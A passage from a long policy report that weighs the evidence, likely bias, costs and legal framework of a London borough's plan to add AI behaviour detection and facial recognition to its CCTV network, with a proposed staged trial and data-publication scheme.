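| Violent crime | 29 | 1.05 (0.95 to 1.16) | −5% |
| Disorder | 5 | 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16) | +1% |
| CCTV with no other measure | 36 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.18) | −8% |
| CCTV with several other measures | 14 | 1.51 (1.22 to 1.88) | −34% |

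Gaffney and colleagues convert the ratios differently and get slightly smaller reductions, of 10% for all crime and 4% for violence.

Violence and disorder are the categories closest to aggression and anti-social behaviour, and for both the confidence interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Piza and colleagues advise using CCTV narrowly, against vehicle and property crime, and not as a "stand-alone" measure. Software to flag aggression would use the cameras against the kinds of crime where the evidence that they work is weakest.

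Police figures may understate how much cameras reduce violence, because operators report fights that would otherwise go unrecorded. Vaseekaran Sivarajasingam, Jonathan Shepherd and Kent Matthews (2003) therefore used hospital records as well when they compared five English town centres that had installed CCTV with five that had not. Police recorded more violence in the towns with cameras, yet assault injuries at emergency departments fell there relative to the other towns. One explanation is that operators sent help before fights got worse. Behaviour detection could have the same effect, and police records alone could hide the benefit or even make it look like a rise in crime.

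Other reviews agree on a modest overall effect but not on where it occurs. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* summarises several. A 2009 review of 44 studies by Brandon Welsh and David Farrington found that cameras reduced crime by 16% overall and by 51% in car parks, with no significant effect elsewhere. A 2017 review by Gustav Alexandrie included only randomised and natural experiments, which are better at ruling out other causes. Some of its seven studies found reductions of 24% to 28% on public streets and in urban underground stations, mostly in property crime, but there was no effect in parking facilities. With so few studies, the disagreement about car parks may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one row of the table.

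In 2020 Piza's team published a further analysis of 76 studies, which found the largest reductions in schemes run by security personnel. In 2023 Gaffney and colleagues still regarded the 2019 review as the best available evidence, but rated it "low" on a standard checklist for reviews, partly because it did not assess the risk of bias in each study. The results also varied widely from place to place, so the average of 12% is a poor forecast for King Street.

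### Adding software to cameras that already exist

The reviews offer one argument for behaviour detection. Schemes in which people watched live pictures had a relative effect size of 1.17, while schemes that only recorded had no clear effect, at 1.02. If live monitoring causes the difference, software that draws attention to the borough's unwatched cameras might bring some of the same benefit.

But schemes with live monitoring may differ in other ways, such as closer links with the police. An experiment in Newark, New Jersey, suggests that these links matter. Eric Piza, Joel Caplan, Leslie Kennedy and Andrew Gilchrist (2015) randomly assigned some of the city's camera sites to receive extra monitoring, backed by patrol cars that responded only to what the operators saw. Violent crime and disorder fell at those sites compared with sites that had ordinary CCTV. The experiment doesn't show whether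 the extra monitoring would have had any effect without the patrol cars, and it used human operators rather than AI.

None of this evidence comes from a controlled test of AI analytics on existing cameras. The Victorian Government in Australia, summarising the 2019 review for local councils, noted that nobody had yet tested whether emerging monitoring technologies worked. The later trials at Willesden Green and in France assessed alerts but did not compare crime at matched sites with and without the software. Any figure for how much crime the borough's upgrade would prevent is therefore a guess.

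### The Croydon pilot

Supporters of the borough's live facial recognition cameras can cite a pilot in Croydon, where the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture at each end of the high street. Between October 2025 and March 2026, police made 173 arrests as more than 470,000 people passed the cameras, or about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports one false alert, and says crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier. Offences of violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

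The arrests are solid evidence that live facial recognition finds wanted people. They included a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years and a man wanted for rape. Another 37 arrests were for breaching court conditions. Some cases have already led to prison sentences, and the three examples the force gave ranged from four to 18 months. In such cases the camera helps police bring someone to court, but the evidence against that person often comes from elsewhere.

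The fall in crime is much harder to attribute to the cameras. They ran only during 24 operations, when officers were present. One arrest every 35 minutes implies about 100 hours of use in six months, or a little over 2% of the time. The cameras could still have reduced crime at other hours by removing prolific offenders or deterring people who didn't know when the cameras were on. But the police chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and crime tends to fall somewhat in unusually bad places even if nobody does anything. The presence of officers at each operation may also have deterred crime.

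Crime was also falling elsewhere. Recorded offences across London fell by 3% in the year to March 2026, according to the Greater London Authority. Lawless (2026), in *London's mayor says falling crime shows the city is safe*, reported that "neighbourhood crime", which includes phone theft and burglary, fell by 14% in the year to June, and by more than a third in Westminster. These figures cover different offences and periods, so they can't be compared directly with Croydon's 10.5%. A fair test would have compared the same offences in the same months in similar town centres. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) noted that the force gave no evidence directly linking LFR to the fall in violence against women and girls.

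Results from Essex are less favourable. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge studied the county's LFR deployments in a report listed by Essex Police, and Big Brother Watch says they found "no noticeable impact on crime" during or after deployments. Big Brother Watch opposes the technology, however, and a small effect from occasional van visits would be hard to detect. Arrest rates also vary, depending heavily on who is on the watchlist and who walks past. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, drawing on a company announcement, reports 57 arrests from 353,000 faces, or one per 6,200.

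Croydon's rate should not be applied to the 500 cameras. When LFR correctly matches someone, the police already have a reason to look for them, and officers a few metres away can check their identity. A behaviour alert concerns someone nobody was looking for. An operator has to interpret what happened, and the people involved may leave before anyone reaches them. High accuracy in face matching is also not evidence that other software can distinguish a fight from a game.

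The council may also not learn how many arrests its own LFR cameras produce, as its officers acknowledged in the cabinet report, because the police would make the arrests and hold the records. Hammersmith and Fulham Council's *Social Inclusion and Community Safety Policy and Accountability Committee Minutes* (2025) record that police had made about 23 arrests in five LFR deployments in the borough since April 2025. When a councillor asked how many faces police had scanned in those deployments, the police commander agreed to provide the number after the meeting. The council would find it easier to secure an agreement to share such data before it installs 20 cameras than afterwards.

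### Displacement and response times

The borough would gain little if the cameras merely pushed crime into the next street. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, Piza and colleagues found displacement in only six of the 50 studies that could have shown it, and in 15 crime also fell in nearby areas. At the November 2025 committee meeting, however, the chair said that extra policing at Shepherd's Bush Green and Hammersmith Broadway had displaced crime and anti-social behaviour to neighbouring wards. The minutes give no figures for this, and the chair was describing patrols rather than cameras, but alerts from the cameras would also bring patrols.

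Offenders can't see which cameras have the software, so it might both displace and deter less crime than new cameras do.

Police availability probably limits the benefit more than displacement does. The committee heard that the target for an emergency response was 15 minutes. Suppose a fight lasts three minutes and the software alerts an operator after 20 seconds, two minutes before a passer-by would have phoned. The police might then arrive about two minutes sooner, but still long after the fight was over. They could still help an injured person or catch someone nearby.

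It is not clear that the police will get more officers. In Government Business' *Neighbourhood crime down in London*, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, describes the force as "shrinking", with less money and fewer officers. But Hammersmith and Fulham's Law Enforcement Team may be closer to an incident than the police, and the borough's camera operators can reach both by radio. In a 2005 evaluation of 13 English CCTV schemes, Martin Gill and Angela Spriggs found that many control rooms had no direct line to the police. Operators who saw a crime could only dial 999, and their calls got no priority.

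Speakers might help when nobody can reach the scene. The council plans to fit them to 50 cameras, and an operator who sees a fight starting could tell the people involved that the control room is watching. They might ignore the warning, but giving it would take little effort once the speaker is in place.

### Costs

The AI upgrade would cost up to £1.5 million, six times the £250,000 the council is spending on preventing violence against women and girls. The council has not published results for that work, its patrols or its gangs unit that would allow a comparison of crimes prevented per pound, so the costs show only how much other work the same money could fund.

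Studies of CCTV's costs and benefits reach widely different results, but Gaffney and colleagues report a low return on average. One reason is that cameras have one of their largest effects on car theft, which does relatively little harm per offence. Installation accounts for most of the cost of a typical scheme, and the borough has already paid for its cameras, so adding analytics could be better value than building a new network, even if the analytics have only a small effect.

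Even a small reduction in crime could justify the upgrade's cost of £500,000 a year. Matthew Heeks and colleagues (2018), in research for the Home Office, estimated the economic and social cost of a violent crime with injury at £14,050 in 2015/16 prices. On a rough calculation, preventing about 36 such crimes a year would cover the cost of the upgrade. Adjusting for inflation would lower that number, while counting the time of operators and patrols and the harm to people stopped by mistake would raise it.

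Preventing three crimes a month across 500 cameras seems possible, but the effect would be hard to detect. If the streets concerned had 1,000 such crimes a year, the total could easily rise or fall by 30 through chance alone. The council could not tell from its annual crime figures whether the software had paid for itself or had no effect.

### A staged trial

A better test would switch the software on in stages. The council could divide the 500 cameras into about 50 sites and group similar sites, such as station entrances or housing estates. It would draw lots within each group to decide which sites came first, and add ten sites every two months. Each month, it could compare sites where operators were receiving alerts with similar sites where they were not. A hot summer or a new borough-wide police operation would affect both sets of sites.

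Until a site's turn came, the software could run there with its alerts hidden and still record when each detected incident began. The main measure would be the time from then until help arrived. This is much easier to study than crime totals because every incident provides a measurement. With 20 incidents a day, the rough figure used earlier to estimate false alerts, a few months could be enough to detect a difference of a minute or two.

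Operators busy with alerts from other sites might watch the hidden-alert sites less closely. Response times at the hidden-alert sites would then get worse, making the software look better than it was. The council could check for this by comparing response times at those sites with their response times before the trial.

The council should also collect anonymised hospital figures on assault injuries, and count offences in the streets around each site to check whether crime had moved there. For falls, it could ask the ambulance service whether anyone else had already called. Tracking charges and convictions would take another year or two of follow-up with the police and prosecutors, and there might still be too few to compare.

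Somebody independent of the council and the supplier should analyse the results, using measures chosen in advance. Before the first site goes live, the council should also publish how much improvement it would require to keep the software.

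## Who would be watched most and who would bear the errors

In August 2025, a month before the cabinet vote, Hammersmith and Fulham council set out how its camera plan might affect different groups of residents. It acknowledged that facial recognition makes more errors with darker-skinned people, and that the proposed sites for live cameras were in areas with large Black and multi-ethnic populations. It saw a risk that the plan would disproportionately criminalise some communities, reduce residents' trust in the council and lead to a legal challenge.

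All of these findings concern facial recognition. The council did not assess software that flags aggression or falls, which is understandable if nobody had yet proposed it. But adding a function later calls for a new assessment of whom it affects, and there is no sign that the council did one. The council's December 2025 notice of the direct award for AI comes with no equality assessment. No later assessment or conclusion from the council's ethics board has come to light.

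The findings about faces do not show who would bear a behaviour detector's errors, because the detector may not use faces at all. In facial recognition, the harm depends on which step goes wrong. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of the faces in 16,256 images and found that software was notably worse at detecting Black people's faces. Detection comes before matching, so a person whose face the software misses triggers no alert. Missed faces could make it harder to find a missing Black child, but wrongful stops come from false matches, which have their own error rate.

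That rate is low on London's streets. According to the London Assembly motion of July 2026, the Metropolitan Police had 12 false alerts and no false arrests in 2025, from more than three million faces. These figures are good evidence against mass misidentification, but the motion did not give the ethnicity of the people wrongly flagged.

### How small differences multiply

Unequal treatment can come from the position of the cameras, from the software, or from the people who respond to its alerts. The effects multiply:

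**unwarranted approaches = hours in view × false alerts per hour in view × share of false alerts that lead to an approach**

An unwarranted approach here means a patrol or police officer questioning someone who has done nothing wrong. The figures in this example are invented, and each column describes 1,000 people over a year.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours in view of the upgraded cameras | 100,000 | 50,000 |
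| False alerts per 1,000 hours in view | 3 | 2 |
| False alerts | 300 | 100 |
| Share of false alerts that lead to an approach | 20% | 10% |
| Unwarranted approaches | 60 | 10 |

Members of Group A face six times as many unwarranted approaches, although the disparity at any single stage is at most twofold. An audit of the software alone would find a ratio of 1.5, which the council might consider tolerable.

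### Where the cameras are

The borough's network covers housing estates as well as streets. A council tenant may pass several cameras on the way to the bus stop, while a homeowner on a side street may pass none. The council has not said which 500 cameras it would upgrade, so residents cannot tell whether the software would monitor tenants more than other people.

Other councils have put facial recognition where people cannot easily avoid it. Liberty Investigates found that Preston's only camera with a watchlist is in its "One Stop Shop", where residents go for help with welfare and benefits. Preston said it used the watchlist for people banned from the town hall. Hammersmith and Fulham has announced nothing similar.

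The Metropolitan Police's most common reason for deploying live facial recognition in a place is that it is a crime hotspot. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, quotes the force's definition of a hotspot, which is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the speed at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. Officers can identify one from crime data, intelligence or "operational experience as to future criminality", which leaves a good deal to their judgement. Garbett, who wants the police to stop using the technology, reports that they deploy it disproportionately in areas with more Black, Asian or mixed-ethnicity residents than the London average.

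Councillor Lucy Richardson raised the same concern at the scrutiny committee on 18 November 2025. According to Hammersmith and Fulham Council's minutes, Richardson compared the use of the technology to stop and search, said that half of the previous year's deployments had been in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents, and asked for statistics and demographic data. Chief Superintendent Christina Jessah replied that intelligence determined the locations, which were usually the places with the highest footfall. Jessah gave the example of Westfield, which the minutes describe as "quite a multi-racial area with higher number of crimes". The committee recorded Richardson's request as an action for the police.

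Neither side's argument is complete. If about half of London's neighbourhoods have an above-average share of Black residents, chance alone would put roughly half of the deployments in them, so the figure needs to be compared with that baseline. Jessah's point about footfall has some merit, because many people who walk past Westfield live elsewhere, and a census of local residents is a poor guide to who passes a camera. But footfall cannot explain why the police choose one busy place over another. Police intelligence and crime data also partly reflect where officers have already looked for crime.

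Jessah had given an example of this earlier in the same meeting. When a councillor raised concerns about a slight rise in knife offences, Jessah explained that 12 of the 25 additional cases were for possession of a knife or blade and came from proactive stop and search. If officers had searched people elsewhere, some of that increase would have appeared there instead, or not at all.

Behaviour detection could create a similar loop. Police officers told Garbett that arrests from live facial recognition do not count towards an area's crime rate, which depends on where people commit offences. This would limit the problem for facial recognition, though the mayor had yet to confirm it in writing when Garbett wrote. But a fight that an operator notices because of an alert happens in front of the camera. If the operator logs it, that street's figures go up, while a similar fight on a street without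 the software may go unrecorded. A council that used those figures to decide where to add the software next would tend to choose places near the cameras it had already upgraded.

More cameras can also bring more help. Someone who collapses in Shepherd's Bush would be better off if fall detection worked there, and people who live in high-crime areas are often the victims of that crime. An uneven distribution of cameras is therefore not unfair in itself, but it becomes hard to defend if the residents under the most cameras make up most of those approached without good reason and get little of the protection.

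### Whom the software flags

The software has to find a person in the picture before it can judge their behaviour. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) reported that pedestrian detectors did worse with darker-skinned people, and that neither the time of day nor obstructed views explained the gap. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four datasets and found balanced performance by skin tone overall, but significant bias against children, as well as gender differences at night.

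Both studies were about self-driving cars, but the same problem would arise in a CCTV control room. If the software does not detect a child, it cannot raise an alert when the child falls or someone attacks them. This kind of error would leave the child less protected rather than wrongly suspected.

The most direct evidence on behaviour comes from Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026), in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*. They tested models that label what a person is doing, using computer-generated clips in which an animated figure repeated exactly the same movement with seven different skin tones. The clothes, camera position and background stayed the same. For each pair of skin tones they calculated a divergence rate:

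**divergence rate = movements that get a different label ÷ all movements tested**

Researchers started with five models, dropped two that could barely recognise the actions, and found that the other three all reacted to skin tone. A model that paid attention only to movement would have scored zero, because its labels would not have changed with skin tone. In one example, a model labelled a lighter-skinned figure as "cartwheeling" and a darker-skinned figure making the same movement as performing "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art. A similar mistake could lead a model to label play as fighting. The most accurate model, TC-CLIP, also changed its labels most often, so a council that bought the most accurate product would not necessarily get the fairest.

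The researchers then tested whether some pairs of skin tones produced significantly more changes than others. Seven skin tones make 21 pairs for each model, and with so many comparisons a few will look significant by chance. After a standard correction for this, nearly all the significant results disappeared. The models were sensitive to skin tone, but the study did not establish a consistent bias involving any particular tone.

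It could also have missed one. The divergence rate measures how often the label changes, not the direction of the change, so a model that turned "dancing" into "fighting" for darker skin would get the same score as one that did so for lighter skin. Each clip also contained a single figure, no more than about six metres from the camera, so none could show a fight or resemble the view from a tall pole on King Street.

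Băltărețu and colleagues found that the background also affected the models' predictions. In an autumn park, the models tended to choose from a small set of labels, such as golf, whatever the figure was doing. In real footage, an estate stairwell or the front of a pub might raise the score in the same way if such places often appeared in training clips of violence. People who live or socialise there would then set off more false alerts, regardless of their skin colour.

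Anomaly detectors carry a different risk because they flag what is rare as suspicious. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) reproduces an example in which 21 of the 32 faces that the software rated most normal were women's, while 20 of the 32 it rated most abnormal were men's. A biased detector could wrongly mark a whole group as overly aggressive. Leaving ethnicity out of the data does not reliably prevent this, since neural networks can learn substitutes for it. Researchers have done little work on what causes such bias when the training data has no labels.

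Language models' answers depend heavily on the question. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, gave three models frames from 928 American doorbell videos and asked whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. Human annotators saw a theft or break-in in 39% of the videos.

| Model | "Yes" to a crime happening | "Yes" to calling the police |
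|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 44% |

The third model, GPT-4, usually refused to answer the question about the police. The models' advice varied with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, which nobody had given them, but not with the skin tone of the person in the video. Presumably they were reacting to something in the scene, such as the houses. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones may behave quite differently, but the result shows why it isn't enough to test for bias by comparing light-skinned and dark-skinned people, since all three models would have passed that test.

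Jain and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kathleen Fraser and Svetlana Kiritchenko with AI-generated pictures of crime-related scenes. Captions for pictures of Black men were more likely to mention violence and to include weapons that were not there. A system that scores captions instead of pictures could raise an alert because of a weapon that appears only in the caption.

None of these studies tested a fight detector on street cameras. They give good reasons to check the borough's software for bias, but they cannot show whether it would flag Black residents more often than white residents, or by how much.

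### People whose ordinary behaviour looks unusual

The evidence is thinner still for disabled people, autistic people, people in mental distress, rough sleepers and children at play. There are individual examples, such as the wheelchair that counted as an anomaly in early test videos and the rough sleepers who set off TfL's "person on floor" alert. These show that such alerts happen, but they don't provide an error rate for any group.

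The rest has to be inferred from how the software works. An autistic person who paces or flaps their hands might trigger a loitering timer or a raised-arms rule. A classifier might mistake a lively conversation in British Sign Language for the start of a fight, because both can involve fast arm movements at close range. It could flag someone with an unsteady walk as about to fall. It could also flag children's play-fights, as in the example of the teenagers outside the Tube station.

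Rough sleepers could trigger repeated alerts. If a camera had a ten-minute loitering limit and its timer restarted after each alert, a man sleeping in a doorway for eight hours would trigger 48 alerts, all of them correct under the rule. A few people could account for a large share of a camera's alerts, and the patrol would come to recognise them.

An alert may be meant to help a person in distress. TfL, for example, chose some of its time limits to find people at risk of suicide. An alert could save a life if it brings someone trained to help, but a uniformed officer asking them why they are hanging around could make things worse. The council would have to decide in advance which alerts call for a welfare check and which for enforcement.

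### Whom operators already choose to watch

Supporters of the software can fairly reply that human operators are biased too. *The Maximum Surveillance Society*, by Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong (1999), provides the best-known British evidence. In the mid-1990s, researchers spent 592 hours in three control rooms and recorded 888 "targeted surveillances". Most were occasions when an operator watched a person or group for more than a minute, but some were requests from outside, for example from the police.

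Of the people targeted, 93% were men, 39% were teenagers and 31% were Black. Black people were between one and a half and two and a half times as likely to be targets as their share of the local population would suggest. The reasons differed as well:

| Group | Share watched for "no obvious reason" |
|---|---|
| Black people | 68% |
| White people | 35% |
| Teenagers | 65% |
| People over 30 | 21% |

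The surveillance in the study led to 45 police deployments and 12 arrests. The researchers had to judge age and ethnicity from a screen, and the study is about 30 years old, so its percentages should not be applied to Hammersmith and Fulham's operators, although they do a similar job to the operators in the study. Hammersmith & Fulham Council says its operators look for crime proactively, so they choose whom to follow, but it has published no figures on those choices.

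Software could reduce this kind of selection. A detector for punches and kicks is not designed to flag a teenager who is standing still, and it analyses footage from a quiet residential road as closely as footage from outside a station. If operators spent time checking alerts instead of picking people out by appearance, fewer people would be watched for no obvious reason. This would work best with a narrow, visible definition of what triggers an alert, and few enough alerts for operators to check them properly.

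The software could also reproduce operators' choices about whom to watch. If a supplier trained a classifier on clips that operators had saved, and the operators had mostly followed young Black men, those men would be overrepresented in the training examples. If a model were instead prompted to look for "suspicious" behaviour, who it flagged would depend on associations it had learned in training. And if operators kept choosing targets as before whenever there was no alert, the software would only add to the existing surveillance.

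Bias can also return when an operator reviews the clip. The software might give the same score to two office workers wrestling outside a pub and two Black teenagers wrestling outside a station, but an operator could decide that the office workers are playing and send a patrol to the teenagers.

One practical advantage of software is that every alert leaves a record, so an auditor could sample a year's alerts and the responses to them. Norris and Armstrong's team had to sit beside operators for hundreds of hours to find out whom the operators were watching.

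### What happens after an alert

Figures for live facial recognition suggest that false alerts are a poor measure of the burden on the public. Garbett reports that in 2025 the technology led the Metropolitan Police to arrest 1,130 people and to stop 925 others against whom they took no further action. There were only 12 false alerts that year, so nearly all of the 925 must have been correctly matched. Officers probably stopped some of them to check their court conditions. The stops may have been justified, but a count of false alerts would leave out almost all of them.

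Some police encounters leave no record. Garbett asked whether people who are stopped could have a written record, for example to explain why they were late for work. The mayor replied that police do not have to make one when they stop and speak to somebody, whether because of facial recognition or for another reason. If patrols treated behaviour alerts the same way, the borough could not count unwarranted approaches or compare them between groups.

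Garbett cites a 2019 London Policing Ethics Panel report, which found that younger people and people from Asian, Black and mixed ethnic groups were much more likely to say they would stay away from events with live facial recognition. People who say this may not actually stay away, but the council could lose some residents' trust before its software makes a mistake, as its own equality findings recognised.

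### The data that would settle the matter

The demographic data that Richardson requested would help answer the part of the question about where police deployments take place. Assessing behaviour detection on 500 cameras would require much more data.

| Stage | What the council would need to publish | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The number of upgraded cameras in each ward and on each estate, with the functions in use and their hours | The people who pass each site, and violence recorded by hospitals and emergency calls |
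| Software | False alerts and missed incidents by apparent age, sex and ethnicity, and by use of a wheelchair or other mobility aid | The same characteristics in a random sample of people in view |
| Operators' response to alerts | The share dismissed and the share passed to a patrol, for each group | Decisions by a second reviewer who does not know the first operator's |
| Operators' own choices | A sample of the people they follow without an alert | The same figures from before the software arrived |
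| Response on the street | Every approach after an alert, with the reason and outcome, including those where nothing further happened | Approaches by the same patrols without an alert |

Independent reviewers could do this by noting apparent characteristics in a sample of clips and publishing only the totals, so the council would not need to record everyone's ethnicity. The reviewers would sometimes be wrong, particularly about age and ethnicity, but the comparison would still be useful if they judged the flagged people and the random sample in the same way.

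That method would not work for autism or most mental illness, which reviewers cannot see. Instead, before the software went live, the council could pay disabled and autistic people to use the street as they normally would in front of the cameras, and count the alerts. It could also ask homelessness charities which of their clients had been approached by patrols, and how often.

The council would need large samples to tell whether errors fell more heavily on one group. Suppose Black people made up 30% of those in view and 40% of those in false alerts. That gap could easily be chance in a sample of 50 false alerts, but almost certainly not in a sample of 1,000. Patrols would approach people much less often than the system raised alerts, so the council might need a year or more of records to make the same comparison for mistaken approaches.

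## What the law requires and where it leaves gaps

No British statute mentions behaviour detection. A council that wants software to flag aggression must comply with general laws on cameras, personal data, equality and privacy. It must assess the privacy risks before it starts, and it must try to find out whether the software is biased. But none of these laws specifies which behaviour a council may look for, and the strictest data protection rules, which cover biometric data, probably don't apply to software that doesn't identify people.

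The table lists the rules in roughly the order the council would encounter them. Judicial review is a court case about whether a public body acted lawfully.

| Rule | Who can enforce it | What the council should have in writing | Published for the AI upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, section 163 | The High Court, through judicial review | Nothing in particular, but it must consult the police | The cabinet report mentions talks with the police about LFR |
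| Data protection law | The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the courts | A data protection impact assessment | None has come to light |
| Surveillance Camera Code of Practice | Nobody directly, though courts can take it into account | Published rules for using the system, and regular reviews | None has come to light for behaviour alerts |
| Equality Act 2010, section 149 | The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the High Court | Evidence that it considered equality, usually an impact assessment | The findings of August 2025, on facial recognition |
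| Human Rights Act 1998 (right to private life) | The courts | A clear policy that the public can read | None has come to light for behaviour alerts |

### The power to install cameras

Under section 163, a council may provide equipment to record events on any land in its area if it considers this will help prevent crime or support victims. It must consult the chief officer of police first. Alerts about fights fit easily within this power. Alerts about falls fit less well, because collapsing is not a crime. For those, the council could probably rely on the Localism Act 2011, which lets councils do most things an individual may do. A lack of legal power is therefore unlikely to stop the plan.

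The duty to consult the police is not much of an obstacle either. Council officers had spoken to the police about LFR before the cabinet voted. There is no published record of them discussing aggression software, and lawyers could argue over whether connecting software to an existing camera is a new step that requires consultation.

Stricter rules can apply when a council follows a particular person. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, a council needs authorisation, approved by a magistrate, for covert surveillance planned as part of a specific investigation. An operator who watches a fight on a visible street camera needs no such approval. But the council also wants to track suspects across the borough. If its investigators used the cameras to follow someone secretly for a week, they could well need a magistrate's approval.

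### Data protection and the impact assessment

Footage in which a person could be recognised is personal data, even if nobody tries to recognise them. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) governs most of a council's use of such data. A separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018 covers law enforcement by the police and, within limits, by other bodies with statutory enforcement functions. Some of the control room's work could fall under each. Both regimes require a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing, and the UK GDPR always requires one for large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places, which would clearly include 500 cameras with analytics.

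In the assessment, the council must describe what it will do with the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will reduce them. It could hardly do this well for aggression software without estimating false alerts and planning how to handle them. It must seek residents' views "where appropriate". If a high risk remains, it must consult the ICO before it starts processing the data. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes, for example if someone switches on a new function.

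The council does not have to publish the assessment, although the ICO encourages organisations to do so. The lack of a published assessment is therefore not evidence that the council broke the law, but it means residents cannot tell whether anyone assessed aggression detection as well as facial recognition.

The ICO can fine public bodies, but in recent years it has mostly reprimanded them instead. In 2024, for example, it reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which had used facial recognition to take canteen payments without first completing an impact assessment. A council that made the same mistake would probably face embarrassment and an instruction to correct it.

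Individuals can complain to the ICO or sue, but only if they know something happened. If a patrol questions a teenager outside a station, the teenager may never learn that the patrol came because of an alert. People also have a right to object when a public body processes their data for a public task, but this is of little use to someone walking past a camera that analyses everyone.

### Automated decisions since the 2025 Act

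The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the law on automated decisions. Previously, with a few exceptions, an organisation could not let software make a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone without human involvement. Since February 2026 it usually can, if it tells the person about the decision, lets them contest it and has a human reconsider it on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, including biometric data used for identification.

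The law on automated decisions is unlikely to restrict behaviour alerts much, because it applies only to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". An operator who watches the clip and decides whether to send a patrol is clearly involved in a meaningful way. One who forwards every alert after a glance, which could easily happen on a busy night, may not be. A short conversation with a patrol probably would not count as significant, but a fine or an order to leave the area might.

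### The Surveillance Camera Code

The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 requires councils in England to "have regard" to a code of practice issued by the Home Secretary, which the government last revised in 2021. The Act's definition of a surveillance camera system includes equipment for processing or checking images, so the code covers analytics software as well as cameras.

The code has 12 principles, including that an operator should have a specified purpose that meets a pressing need, publish clear rules, and regularly review whether the system is still justified. Under the code's guidance, public consultation is also an important part of deciding whether a system is proportionate.

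Under Principle 12, any reference database that a system compares images against should be accurate and up to date. This suits facial recognition and number plate recognition, but behaviour detection has no such database, and no principle specifically addresses how often software may be wrong about what people are doing.

Ignoring the code is not an offence in itself. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, can promote the code and report on how well it works, but cannot inspect a council's control room or order the council to change anything.

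### The equality duty and the Bridges case

Section 149 of the Equality Act requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations. It does not explicitly require an equality impact assessment, but councils usually write one to show that they considered these matters in time. Hammersmith & Fulham Council lists such an assessment among the documents for its December 2025 equipment contract, which did not include the AI upgrade.

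The Court of Appeal considered how much this duty requires in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued after the force twice used live facial recognition near him in Cardiff. The judges found no clear evidence that the software was biased, but ruled that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never tried to find out, either directly or through independent tests. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable, but held that it did not relieve the force of its own duty.

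This reasoning applies beyond facial recognition and the police. A council that bought an aggression detector because the supplier said it was fair would be in much the same position as South Wales Police. It would have even less excuse now that researchers have shown some action-recognition models react to skin tone. Of the existing rules, the equality duty probably gives residents their best argument for seeing test results before the software goes live.

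### Private life on a public street

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the Human Rights Act makes it binding on councils. A council may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law" and only as far as necessary for a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime.

The European Court of Human Rights applied Article 8 to a council's cameras in *Peck v United Kingdom* (2003). A CCTV operator in Brentwood, Essex, saw a man in the street with a knife and alerted the police. The man was suicidal, and he later accepted that the camera might have saved his life. But the council also gave the media pictures from the footage in which people who knew him could recognise him. The court held that this violated his right to private life. It also said that watching a street without recording it does not normally interfere with private life, but that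 making a systematic or permanent record may.

Behaviour detection is hard to place on either side of that distinction, because the software analyses everyone, like an operator with unlimited attention, but may keep a record only of people who trigger alerts. How long the system retains scores and tracking data could therefore matter in court as well as in the impact assessment.

Bridges also won part of his Article 8 claim. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found the force's data protection impact assessment defective, because the force had wrongly assumed that its policies complied with Article 8.

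Bridges lost on proportionality, however. The judges accepted that the benefits outweighed the negligible effect on him, and they did not give that effect more weight because many other people had also walked past. A council could use this reasoning to defend software that scores thousands of passers-by for a few seconds each. This part of the ruling is a serious difficulty for campaigners who object to monitoring people without suspicion, because they see the number of people monitored as central.

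### The 2026 ruling on the Metropolitan Police

The Metropolitan Police adopted a new live facial recognition (LFR) policy on 11 September 2024. Shaun Thompson, who works with young people affected by violence, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged it in the High Court. The court dismissed their claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) on 21 April 2026, the day Big Brother Watch published its disclosure about Hammersmith and Fulham. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had intervened in the case, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026).

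Local Government Lawyer reported that the judges found the policy compatible with Article 8 and with the rights to free expression and assembly. They held that it gave "an adequate indication of the circumstances in which LFR will be used", as quoted in Twickenham Nub News' *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition*.

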